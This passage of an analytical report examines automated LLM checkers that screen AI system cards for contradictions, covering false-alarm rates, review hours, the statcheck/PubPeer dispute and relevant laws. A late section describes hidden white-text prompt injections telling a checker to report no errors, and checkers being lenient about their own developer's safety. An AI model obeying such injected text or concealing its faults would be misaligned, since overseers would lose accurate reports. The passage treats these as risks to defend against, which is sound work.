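Kim and colleagues also found that the false-alarm rate varied widely between AI conferences. Averaged over 18 checkers, it was 44% for papers from ICML, 36% for ICLR and 32% for NeurIPS, but only 13% for AAAI and 9% for CVPR. The difference probably reflects how easy the papers are to look up, not their quality. Every correct AAAI and CVPR entry in the test had a DOI, a permanent identifier that makes a paper easy to find, while none of the correct entries from the other three conferences did.

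The checkers did worst on recent work. All 18 flagged too many of the 35 genuine preprints from February 2026, and 15 flagged every one. The researchers conclude that the burden falls on people who publish recent or poorly indexed work, but it falls more precisely on those who cite that work, because the checkers judge bibliography entries.

System cards describe models and benchmarks that may be newer than the checker's training data. A checker that relies on that data could flag a correct model name or release date as impossible, so its instructions should limit it to contradictions within the card.

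If the screener wrongly flags the same share of claims in every card, a developer that publishes 3,000 checkable claims will get ten times as many false flags as one that publishes 300. Ranking developers by flags per card would therefore penalize those that disclose more. It would be fairer to compare confirmed errors per checkable claim.

### How long a flag takes to settle

The closest measured parallel may be software that scans computer code for bugs without running it. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) studied 433 alarms from such a program at the Chinese company Tencent, of which 328 (76%) were false. Developers who routinely check these alarms estimated in interviews that each takes 10 to 20 minutes on average. A second person rechecks each alarm that the first considers false, to avoid missing a real bug.

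Security reports take much longer to check. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used open-source data transfer program curl, wrote in *Death by a thousand slops* (2025) that three or four members of the security team each spend 30 minutes to three hours on every report. That is 1.5 to 12 working hours per report, and only about 5% of the reports in the first half of 2025 had turned out to be real vulnerabilities.

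By April 2026, the reports to curl had improved. Almost all of them involved AI, and 15% to 16% were confirmed vulnerabilities, according to *High-Quality Chaos* (2026). But there were about twice as many reports as in 2025, so the team had more to read and more real problems to fix. Higher precision reduces the time wasted per real error without necessarily reducing the total workload.

Checking a document can be quicker than checking a security report. First-time users of *INSPECT-SR*, a checklist for identifying untrustworthy medical trials, took a median of 45 minutes to assess a whole trial, although times varied widely. Checking a single flag with the relevant pages attached should take less time.

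Some conference organizers ask several people to confirm a flag. ICLR (2026) used software to find references to nonexistent papers, and reports that the software had a "significant false positive rate". For instance, it flagged foreign-language papers whose titles the authors had translated into English. At least three people reviewed each paper with a flagged reference before the conference rejected it. ACL, a conference on language technology, also had experts review every flagged citation, and found over 100 accepted papers that cited nonexistent work. Neither conference reports how many hours the reviews took.

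### Flags that need the developer's logs

A reader with only the card can confirm that two figures contradict each other, but usually needs the developer's records to find out which is right. When two scores differ and the card doesn't specify the harness for one of them, outside readers can't tell whether the difference is an error, however long they spend checking, and can only ask the developer.

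Checking logs is also slower. For *SWE-Cycle* (2026), a test of AI coding agents, three professionals checked whether an automated judge had scored the agents' work correctly. They compared its verdicts with the code, a reference solution and the logs from running the code, and averaged one task per hour. A developer's staff may be faster with their own logs, or slower if the test is months old and the person who ran it has left.

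### Hours per card and per year

For a rough estimate based on these times, suppose that each flag takes a reader 15 minutes, and that a quarter of the flags also take the developer an hour with the logs. The average flag then takes half an hour, split equally between the reader and the developer.

No official count of system cards seems to exist. The estimate assumes 50 a year, ten with 3,000 checkable claims and forty with 500, for an average of 1,000 per card. The other assumptions are the same as in the earlier table.

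| Base rate | False-alarm rate | Flags per card | Hours per card | Hours per year | Hours per real error found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 1% | 11.2 | 5.6 | 280 | 4.7 |
| 0.2% | 0.1% | 2.2 | 1.1 | 55 | 0.9 |
| 1% | 1% | 15.9 | 8.0 | 398 | 1.3 |
| 1% | 0.1% | 7.0 | 3.5 | 175 | 0.6 |
| 5% | 1% | 39.5 | 19.8 | 988 | 0.7 |
| 5% | 0.1% | 31.0 | 15.5 | 774 | 0.5 |

Even the heaviest of these workloads adds up to less than one full-time job across the readers and all the developers. The last column is the better guide to whether the time is well spent. Carelessly written cards take the most hours in total but the fewest per real error, because most of the flags on them are correct.

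If 1% of the claims in a 3,000-claim card are wrong and the false-alarm rate is also 1%, the screen would flag about 48 claims. Checking them would take 24 hours, or three working days, which could matter to a developer about to release a model.

The estimate is most sensitive to the time spent checking each flag. If each flag took as long to check as a curl security report, the total would rise from 398 hours to roughly 1,200 to 9,500. That seems too pessimistic, since checking a total doesn't require reproducing an attack.

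Computing costs matter little compared with the hours of human checking. In the planted-error test by Litvak, GPT-5.5 cost about 30 cents per paper and produced about 51 comments. At 15 minutes each, those comments would take almost 13 hours to check. Corrected versions of a card also need another check, which can cost less than the first. *KAPPA* (2026) describes a system of AI agents that checks proofs in statistics papers and redoes only the parts of the check that a correction affects. For three published papers, the second check took 54 to 88 minutes and cost $15 to $31, or 23% to 86% of the cost of the first.

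### Running code and looking things up

Several methods could reduce the number of flags that people have to read, but some also discard real errors. Running code is the safest method for numerical claims. In the test by Zubeldia and colleagues, it didn't reduce recall when the prompt was detailed. Code can prevent false flags caused by bad arithmetic, but not those caused by comparing two scores that weren't supposed to match.

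Letting a model look things up can make false alarms worse. When Kim and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 tools for checking citations, its false-alarm rate rose to about 3.4 times its earlier level. The model tended to flag an entry as soon as one search found no match, although every database lacks some real papers. The researchers compared rules for combining three databases:

| Rule for flagging an entry | Recall | False-alarm rate |
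|---|---|---|
| Any one database has no match | 83.5% | 72.9% |
| Fewer than half have a match | 41.7% | 20.1% |
| None has a match | 25.1% | 4.9% |

The strictest rule removes 93% of the false alarms, but also 70% of the true alarms. If a card checker can't find a number elsewhere in the card, it should not treat that as evidence that the number is wrong.

### A second model that tries to refute

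Du and colleagues got the most impressive reduction in false alarms, removing 94% to 98% of them with their best method. It combined a language model with ordinary code analysis. The code analysis works out the conditions a bug would require, and the model judges whether those conditions are possible. The methods they tested cost between a tenth of a cent and 12 cents per alarm.

They describe the recall of this method as high. The exact figure matters a great deal for a card with few errors. On the invented card with ten errors, a filter that removed 94% of the false flags and kept an assumed 90% of the true ones would leave 5.4 true flags and 0.6 false ones. Precision would rise from 38% to 90%, while recall would fall from 60% to 54%.

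The Tencent test covered three types of bug, such as dividing by zero, for which the code determines whether an alarm is real. The method had more trouble with long stretches of code and chains of conditions. In a system card, a contradiction between a summary and a table 100 pages later could cause similar trouble.

A filter can also handle the clear cases and pass only the doubtful ones to the model. Kim and colleagues used bibtex-updater as the filter and passed the 237 of 1,119 entries it couldn't settle to Claude Sonnet 4.6. Recall rose from 82.0% to 99.0%, and the false-alarm rate fell from 5.1% to 3.7%. This result is also an upper bound on performance, because it relies on a program they developed alongside the test. Even with these rates, almost two of every three flags would be false at a base rate of 2%.

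The checker's report also needs checking. In *KAPPA*, a separate fact-checking step found errors in every run's report before anyone received it. For one small example with two lemmas, it found nine errors, one of them major.

### Agreement between models

Requiring several models to agree removes false flags but sharply lowers recall. Kim and colleagues combined the verdicts of twelve models on the same citations. The precision column applies the formula at a base rate of 2%.

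| Models that must flag an entry | Recall | False-alarm rate | Precision at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 of 12 | 99.5% | 88.1% | 2% |
| At least 7 of 12 | 77.9% | 19.1% | 8% |
| At least 11 of 12 | 49.5% | 4.7% | 18% |

Requiring eleven models to agree worked barely better than using Gemini 2.5 Pro alone, which had 47.6% recall and a 5.0% false-alarm rate. A single cautious model would have given almost the same result for much less money.

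Models can also make the same mistake. The researchers asked three models to label 80 citation errors from real incidents and 52 genuine papers that the test had originally mislabeled as fabricated. The majority label was correct for 97.5% of the errors but only 32.7% of the genuine papers. Those papers were unusually hard cases, but a reader would most want a second opinion on cases like these.

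### Ranking by consequence

Ranking puts the most serious flags first, so a reader who runs out of time has at least seen those. A reader who stops there will still miss some serious errors. In the study by Bianchi and colleagues, reading only the errors that GPT-5 rated serious would cut the number of confirmed errors to review by 71%, but would miss 28% of those that people considered serious.

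According to *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026), an AI tool reported 45 security problems, of which the curl team accepted five as vulnerabilities and classified 36 as ordinary bugs. Of the other four, three weren't bugs, and one was so wrong that following its advice would have created the vulnerability it described. The tool's precision was 11% if only vulnerabilities count as correct reports, and 91% if ordinary bugs count too.

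A system card checker could show a similar split, finding many wrong digits but few errors that affect a conclusion about safety. It would make sense to rank flags by the importance of the claim each number supports. A mismatch in a result that supports a claim about weapons risk should come before a larger mismatch in a coding benchmark. Software can find some of these claims by following the card's cross-references, but nobody seems to have tested such a ranking.

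### A pilot study

A small study could replace most of the assumptions above with measurements. Researchers would list every system card published in a year and draw 20 at random, sampling long and short cards separately so that both are represented. They would count the checkable claims using a written rule and save the exact version of each card. They would run all the checks within a few days, because a model's false-alarm rate can change over time.

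Two people who didn't help build the checker would then judge each flag independently and record how long it took. They would label each flag as a confirmed contradiction, a discrepancy with an innocent explanation, or a question for the developer, and a third person would settle disagreements. The researchers should also include some flags they know to be false, with plausible explanations, to measure how often the judges accept them. Language models shouldn't replace these judges, because they often agreed that genuine papers were fake.

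To measure recall, the researchers would plant 100 errors in separate copies of the cards, five per card. If the checker found 60, the margin of error would be about ten percentage points. They would have to prepare many more than 100, because errors made for such tests are often unusable. For *Not Search, But Scan* (2026), a test of whether models can find errors in academic papers, researchers started with 3,500 candidate errors and discarded 1,700. They then revised 1,541 of the remaining 1,800, often because the stated evidence for the error was wrong. In one of the two sets of errors in *FLAWS*, only 19 of 218 valid errors in reported results made it into the final test.

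At an average of 1,000 claims per card, the pilot would cover 20,000 claims. If 1% were wrong and the checker had 60% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate, it would raise about 318 flags on the original cards. If two people each spent 15 minutes on every flag, they would need about 159 hours in total. If the false-alarm rate were 0.1%, there would be only about 20 false flags, which would be enough to estimate the rate as between roughly 0.06% and 0.14%.

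The base rate could be estimated from the other results. If people confirmed 120 errors and the checker found 60% of the planted ones, the cards would contain about 120 / 0.60 = 200 errors, or 1% of the claims. This estimate would be too low if planted errors are easier to find than real ones.

Some flags would remain open because the developer didn't answer or no longer had the logs. The researchers should then report precision as a range. If 60 of 100 flags were confirmed, 20 were rejected and 20 remained open, precision would be between 60% and 80%.

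## When to check and who sees the flags

The same flag can lead to a quiet correction or a public accusation, depending on who receives it and when. Psychologists learned this in 2016, when a researcher published statcheck's output on about 50,000 papers. Some journals have since run the program before publication, when a false alarm takes some of an author's time but causes no embarrassment.

### 50,000 reports on PubPeer

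Chris Hartgerink, then a doctoral student at Tilburg University, ran statcheck on more than 688,000 results from psychology papers. He posted the output to the comment site PubPeer on August 23, 2016, according to the news site Motherboard. Each paper got its own report, even if statcheck had found nothing wrong, and PubPeer emailed the authors. Hartgerink told the Brazilian magazine Pesquisa FAPESP, in *Questioning statistics*, that he wanted the field to benefit immediately, and that releasing only the overall results would not have achieved this.

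Some authors were pleased, including Jennifer Tackett, a psychologist at Northwestern University, who posted her clean report on Twitter and asked whether she could frame it. But Mathias Kauff, a German psychologist whose paper had several flags, said he felt "a bit frightened and exposed". He said the inconsistencies came from rounding and didn't affect his conclusions.

Dorothy Bishop, a psychologist at Oxford, had two papers in the collection. She was irritated to get an email about a PubPeer comment on one of them when the comment reported no errors. The other had two flags, and she agreed that it needed fixing, although she thought the p-values themselves were probably right. She told Retraction Watch (*Here's why more than 50,000 psychology studies are about to have PubPeer entries*) that she would accept the process if the program was right 99% of the time, but would be "really unhappy"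 at 90%, because so many people would waste time rechecking their papers.

At Bishop's lower threshold of 90% accuracy, a program that checks 688,000 results gets about 69,000 of them wrong, which is more than one per paper. At her higher threshold of 99%, it gets about 6,900 wrong, or one for every seven papers. Statcheck's developers measured accuracy that was mostly between the two, but the time authors waste depends on how many flags are false. Bishop addressed this more directly when she told Motherboard that the focus should be on errors that change a paper's conclusions, and that someone should check at least a sample of those by hand.

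Hartgerink agreed that people should always check a flag before acting on it. He defended the clean reports, saying that comments on published papers too often only question them and that endorsing sound work is also valuable. This is reasonable in principle, but a clean report from statcheck covers only the results the program could read. One commenter on the Retraction Watch article worried that after 50,000 posts, nobody would pay attention to any of them.

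### "Methodological terrorism"

The best-known attack from this period had a wider target than statcheck, though the two are often linked. In September 2016, a draft column by Susan Fiske, a Princeton psychologist and former president of the Association for Psychological Science, leaked online. Yarkoni, in *There is no “tone” problem in psychology*, quotes her claim that people at all career stages are leaving the field "because of methodological terrorism". According to Neuroskeptic (2019), in *“Terrorist Fiske Jab” Revisited*, the phrase was aimed at certain bloggers, whom she didn't name.

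The published version, Fiske's *A Call to Change Science's Culture of Shaming*, has "methodological intimidation" instead. It also contains a complaint that seems to refer to Hartgerink's project. Fiske writes that several scientists had received automatic, anonymous emails "correcting" p-values that were merely rounded to two places, and that such demands on researchers' time can amount to harassment. She doesn't name the program, but if it was statcheck, the details are puzzling, because statcheck is designed to accept correct rounding. The scientists may have rounded incorrectly, or the program may have misread their results.

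In *What has happened down here is the winds have changed* (2016), the statistician Andrew Gelman objects that Fiske identifies no terrorists and offers only anecdotes that nobody can check. He also points out that she prefers criticism to be private or moderated, yet made her own attack without peer review or a chance for the other side to respond. He gives an example of why public criticism may be necessary. A reader had recalculated two test statistics in a 2005 paper that Fiske co-wrote. The paper reported them as 5.03 and 11.14, but the reader got 1.8 and 3.3, and the first is no longer statistically significant. The authors maintained that correcting the errors didn't change the paper's conclusion.

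The German Psychological Society's complaint was narrower and more useful. In its statement *Statcheck scans full-text articles for statistical errors and publishes the results* (2016), the society's board objected to the posting because authors didn't know that their papers were being screened and couldn't verify the results or comment on them before they were published. The board wanted authors to have that chance, and wanted PubPeer to remove false alarms immediately, which the board said was hard to arrange. It thought that nobody should use statcheck in scientific articles or public postings until someone had established the program's error rates.

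Statcheck's developers answered on October 25, in Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues' *Response to Statement by the Executive Board of the German Psychological Society* (2016). They explained that the PubPeer project was Hartgerink's own and that statcheck doesn't post anything by itself. They also defended publicity on the practical ground that team members' private messages to authors about errors had not led to a single documented correction.

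Two days later, Hartgerink sent his own reply under the same title. He pointed out that authors received an email and could comment on PubPeer, but conceded that they could do so only after the report appeared. He also thought authors were best placed to verify a flag because they have the raw data. He cited a group of authors who had checked their flags, found misreported degrees of freedom and a typing error, and discussed the mistakes publicly. One of them called the report a "great service".

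Hartgerink was also rescanning all the papers with a newer version of statcheck. The old one had misread a type of t-test as a chi-square test in 151 of the 50,845 papers. That is only 0.3% of the collection, but 151 sets of authors may have had to explain the program's mistake. A commenter at Retraction Watch with experience deploying automated tools had suggested limiting this kind of damage by starting with 1,000 papers, fixing any bugs, and then quadrupling the number each round.

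The society was right that authors should see a flag first, and the developers had good reason to doubt that private letters alone would achieve anything. Hartgerink could have addressed both concerns by sending each author the report with a deadline of a few weeks, then posting it with any reply.

### Use by journals

Journals can give authors that chance before anything is public. Since the beginning of 2017, the European open-access publisher PsychOpen (2017) has run statcheck on every research article it accepts and asked authors to correct any inconsistencies before publication. Armin Günther of PsychOpen described many of the errors as "slips that can easily be prevented". Statcheck was as fallible here as on PubPeer, but authors could explain a false alarm to an editor instead of defending a paper in public.

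*Psychological Science* also adopted statcheck. It is unclear how many other journals have, because editors usually don't tell Nuijten when they start using the program. She said in her interview with APS that she has no list.

The best evidence on whether this works comes from *Implementing statcheck during peer review is related to a steep decline in statistical-reporting inconsistencies*, which Nuijten and Wicherts published in 2024. They compared two journals that had adopted statcheck, *Psychological Science* and the *Journal of Experimental Social Psychology*, with two similar journals that hadn't, the *Journal of Experimental Psychology: General* and the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*. They preregistered their analysis plan and examined more than 147,000 test results in more than 7,000 articles from before and after the first two adopted it.

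A simple before-and-after comparison would be misleading, because psychologists everywhere may have become more careful during those years. The control journals show how much would probably have changed anyway. Suppose that the share of inconsistent p-values fell from 10% to 4% at the adopting journals and from 10% to 8% at the others. These numbers are invented. Logistic regression, the method that Nuijten and Wicherts used, works with odds, meaning the number of inconsistent results divided by the number of consistent ones. The odds would fall to 0.375 times their earlier level at the adopting journals and to 0.78 times at the others, and

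0.375 / 0.78 ≈ 0.48.

The odds of an inconsistency in the adopting journals would therefore be about half what the general trend would predict. The analysis was also multilevel, so it accounted for the fact that results in the same article tend to have the same careful or careless authors.

Nuijten and Wicherts found that inconsistencies declined considerably more steeply at the journals that used statcheck, as did the more serious ones that move a result across the .05 line. They call this "preliminary support" for the program. Nature's news story about the earlier preprint, *‘Spell-Checker for Statistics’ Reduces Errors in the Psychology Literature*, was more definite about cause and effect than the study's design allows.

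The main limitation is that nobody assigned journals to use statcheck at random. An editor who adopts it probably cares about reporting errors and may introduce other reforms around the same time. More careful authors may also prefer to submit to that journal. The study has many test results, about 21 per article, but only two of its four journals adopted statcheck, so something else that happened at either one could account for much of the difference. More articles from the same four journals wouldn't rule that out.

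Another limitation, which matters more for system cards, is that an inconsistency is no longer counted once the three numbers match, whether or not they are right. Nuijten compares a flag to "2 plus 4 equals 5". An author who changes the 5 to a 6 removes the flag, even if the 4 should have been a 3. An author could also rewrite the result in a format that statcheck doesn't read, a gap that Böschen demonstrated with his test strings. There is no sign that many authors do either, but a count of inconsistencies wouldn't reveal it.

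### Three ways to organize the check

A developer could screen its system card before release, a regulator or auditor could do it, or outsiders could screen the published card. The software could be the same in all three cases. The main difference is access to the logs.

| | Developer, before release | Regulator or auditor | Outsiders, after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to logs | Yes | If a law or contract provides it | No |
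| Who pays | The developer | The developer, through fees, or taxpayers | Volunteers, researchers or their funders |
| Who sees the flags first | The staff who wrote the card | The auditor, then the developer | Whoever runs the checker |
| Main weakness | Outsiders can't tell how staff settled the flags | The auditor may depend on the developer | Many flags remain questions |

The developer is in much the same position as a PsychOpen author. Its staff can look up the test run and correct the card, and false alarms only take up their time. Even for a long card with many flags, the work should take a few days, which is little compared with the effort of testing a frontier model. Timing is harder because a complete draft may exist only shortly before release, when staff have the least time to go through logs. It would help to check each chapter as it is finished, then do a last pass to compare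 the chapters with one another and with the executive summary.

If a developer runs the check privately, outsiders have to trust its account of the results. The developer could reduce this problem by publishing a short record with the card that lists the checker's name and version, the number of claims checked, the number of flags, and how many flags led to a change. Outsiders could then run a similar checker on the published card. If they found many obvious contradictions, either the developer's check was poor or someone ignored its results.

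An auditor with access to the logs can do more than a consistency check. It can take a number from the card and trace it to the test that produced it, which is the only way to find an error that the developer repeated everywhere. This is slow, so the auditor would have to choose which numbers to trace. The flagged ones are an obvious place to start, but the auditor should also trace a random sample of the rest. If it traced *n* randomly chosen claims and found no errors, it could be 95% confident that the share of wrong claims is below the value of *p* that solves

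(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

This is about 5% for 60 claims and about 1% for 300. At an hour per claim, the larger sample would take 300 hours, many times longer than settling the flags from an automated screen. Few auditors would check that many claims for a whole card, but it might be worthwhile for the results behind a conclusion about weapons or loss of control.

Confidentiality is another argument for auditors. Some of the information that would settle a flag, such as the details of a dangerous-capability test, shouldn't be public, but an auditor can examine it under a confidentiality agreement. If the developer chooses and pays the auditor, though, the auditor has a reason to be lenient. Public funding removes that incentive, but the regulator then needs staff who understand the tests. Either way, readers need to know what the auditor examined. *Audit Cards* (2025) proposes a standard document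 describing the context of an AI evaluation. For a consistency check, that document should at least specify whether the auditor saw the logs or only the card.

Outsiders can start checking a card without anyone's permission, but they don't have the developer's logs, and the developer doesn't have to answer their questions. They can still get help from other people. If a card reports a surprising score on a public benchmark, for example, the benchmark's creators may know whether the described settings could have produced it.

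The dispute over PubPeer suggests some rules for publishing the results. Outsiders should check each flag themselves, send the plausible ones to the developer, and publish them with any reply after a fixed period. Two weeks would probably be enough, since developers have corrected cards within days and a card loses much of its importance when the next model comes out. The published list should give the version of the card, quote both passages, and mark each flag as confirmed, explained or unanswered. It should be on a page the outsiders can edit, so that they can withdraw false alarms. If they also publish clean reports, they should state what the software checked, because readers could easily mistake "no errors found" next to the name of a powerful AI model for a safety certificate.

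These arrangements work better together than separately. Of the three parties, only the developer can correct an error before anyone relies on it, and outsiders give the developer a reason to check carefully. Starting with the developer also avoids most of the bad feeling that Hartgerink's project caused.

### Removing contradictions without finding the truth

A developer that runs a consistency check could make its card look more accurate without making it so. If a draft has ten contradictions, each between a right figure and a wrong one, and hurried staff settle them by picking at random, they will choose the wrong figure about five times. The published card will then have about five errors that no reader can detect. Without the check, readers would have had ten contradictions to ask about.

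Developers should forbid corrections based on the card alone. Whoever changes a number should first find the test run it came from and record where that run is stored, so that an auditor can later check a sample of the changes. This takes longer, but it is the step that makes the card more accurate. If the logs no longer exist, the developer should print both conflicting figures and say that it can't tell which is right.

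A developer under pressure to reduce its number of flags might gradually replace figures with vague wording. For example, "the model refused nearly all harmful requests" is much less likely to contradict a table than "the model refused 96.1% of harmful requests." Outsiders could watch for this by counting the checkable claims in each new card. A sharp drop from one card to the next would deserve an explanation, even if the new card had no contradictions.

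### A lenient or manipulated checker

Developers will probably use their own models to check their cards, because they have them at hand and won't want to send an unpublished report to a competitor. A model might be lenient toward the company that trained it, perhaps because it was trained on many of the company's favorable descriptions of its own work. Nobody seems to have tested this on system cards. The nearest evidence is a study by Zhang and Abernethy, in which o3 judged fewer of its own flags to be real problems than Gemini did, so a model doesn't necessarily favor its own output. But it could be more lenient when judging a report on its own safety, particularly if it has learned to hide its faults.

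A developer could measure a checker's leniency by planting 100 errors in a system card that make the developer's model look better and 100 that make it look worse, then comparing how many of each the checker finds. If the checker finds around 60% of the errors, a gap of less than about 14 percentage points could be chance. A larger gap might mean only that flattering errors are harder to spot, so the developer should repeat the test with a copy of the card that attributes the model to another company. If the gap disappears, the checker probably favors the developer.

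Ordinary code adds up a column the same way no matter who wrote the table, which is another reason to use fixed rules for the arithmetic. But a model still has to choose which numbers to compare, and it could skip the embarrassing ones. Using a second model from another company for that step would help. Where confidentiality prevents this before release, outsiders can do it afterward.

Text in the card could also steer the checker, as a prompt injection steers an agent. A dishonest developer could hide white text on a white page telling any model that reads the file to report no errors. This would be a foolish risk for a large company, since anyone who selected the text would see it. An accident is more likely, because system cards sometimes reproduce prompt injections and jailbreaks, and the checker may read a working attack that the developer included as an example.

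The checker should treat the whole card as material to examine and never as instructions, although models don't follow that distinction reliably. Comparing the extracted text with an image of each page would expose hidden text. The person running the checker could plant a few obvious errors near passages that quote attacks. If the checker misses these but finds similar errors elsewhere, something on those pages may have influenced it. The checker shouldn't have access to email, other files or the web while it reads, so that the worst a successful attack can do is make the report wrong.

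### The cost of disclosing more

Developers that publish the most in their system cards get the most criticism, because a long card attracts more flags and contains more bad news about the model. If every detailed card brings embarrassing headlines and a thin one brings none, it makes commercial sense to disclose less. Readers would then know less about the models, which is worse than having a long card with some mistakes.

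Counting errors per checkable claim removes part of the unfairness, but a headline about 30 contradictions will reach more people than a footnote about 3,000 claims. One proposed remedy is to pair each criticism with pressure on less transparent companies. A reviewer who objects to a training accident that one developer disclosed would add that a named rival hasn't said whether it had the same accident, so the rival's model may be more dangerous. Reviewers would also credit the good parts of a card and criticize a poor card less harshly than a missing one.

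This is a good habit for human reviewers, and the software could support it by listing the standard topics that each card omits. But a rival's silence is not evidence that it did anything wrong, and a developer could use the comparison to change the subject whenever someone finds a mistake in its card. The pairing also works only if the public reacts to omissions, which are hard to turn into a news story. A legal minimum for disclosure would be more dependable, because companies couldn't escape criticism by publishing nothing.

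### What the law requires

California set such a minimum in its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. The law requires developers of the most computationally demanding models to publish a transparency report by the time they release a new model. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. A developer may include this information in its system card.

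The act prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from a developer's models or about how the developer manages that risk. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. But the prohibition doesn't cover statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. A mistyped coding score is outside the prohibition, and an honest slip in a table of weapons tests would probably be excused.

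New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 barred large developers from knowingly making false or materially misleading statements in the safety documents it required. Later amendments brought the act closer to California's law.

The European Union's AI Act relies more on regulators than on public reports. Developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, including their evaluation results, and provide it to the EU's AI Office on request. For the most capable models, they must also assess and reduce serious risks. The European Commission can fine a developer that supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also demand documents and evaluate a model itself, so it could obtain the records that show whether a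 flagged error is real. These rules do not require developers to publish system cards.

Neither the European nor the Californian law requires anyone to check a report for contradictions, but both may encourage it indirectly. A developer that corrected every error its checker found would have good evidence that it acted in good faith. That would be harder to argue if it had ignored a flag about a weapons test and published the wrong figure. The same reasoning could lead a cautious lawyer to advise against running the checker, since a company can't be accused of ignoring a flag it never received. Outsiders can remove that incentive by sending their own flags to the developer, which then knows about the problem whether or not it ran a check.
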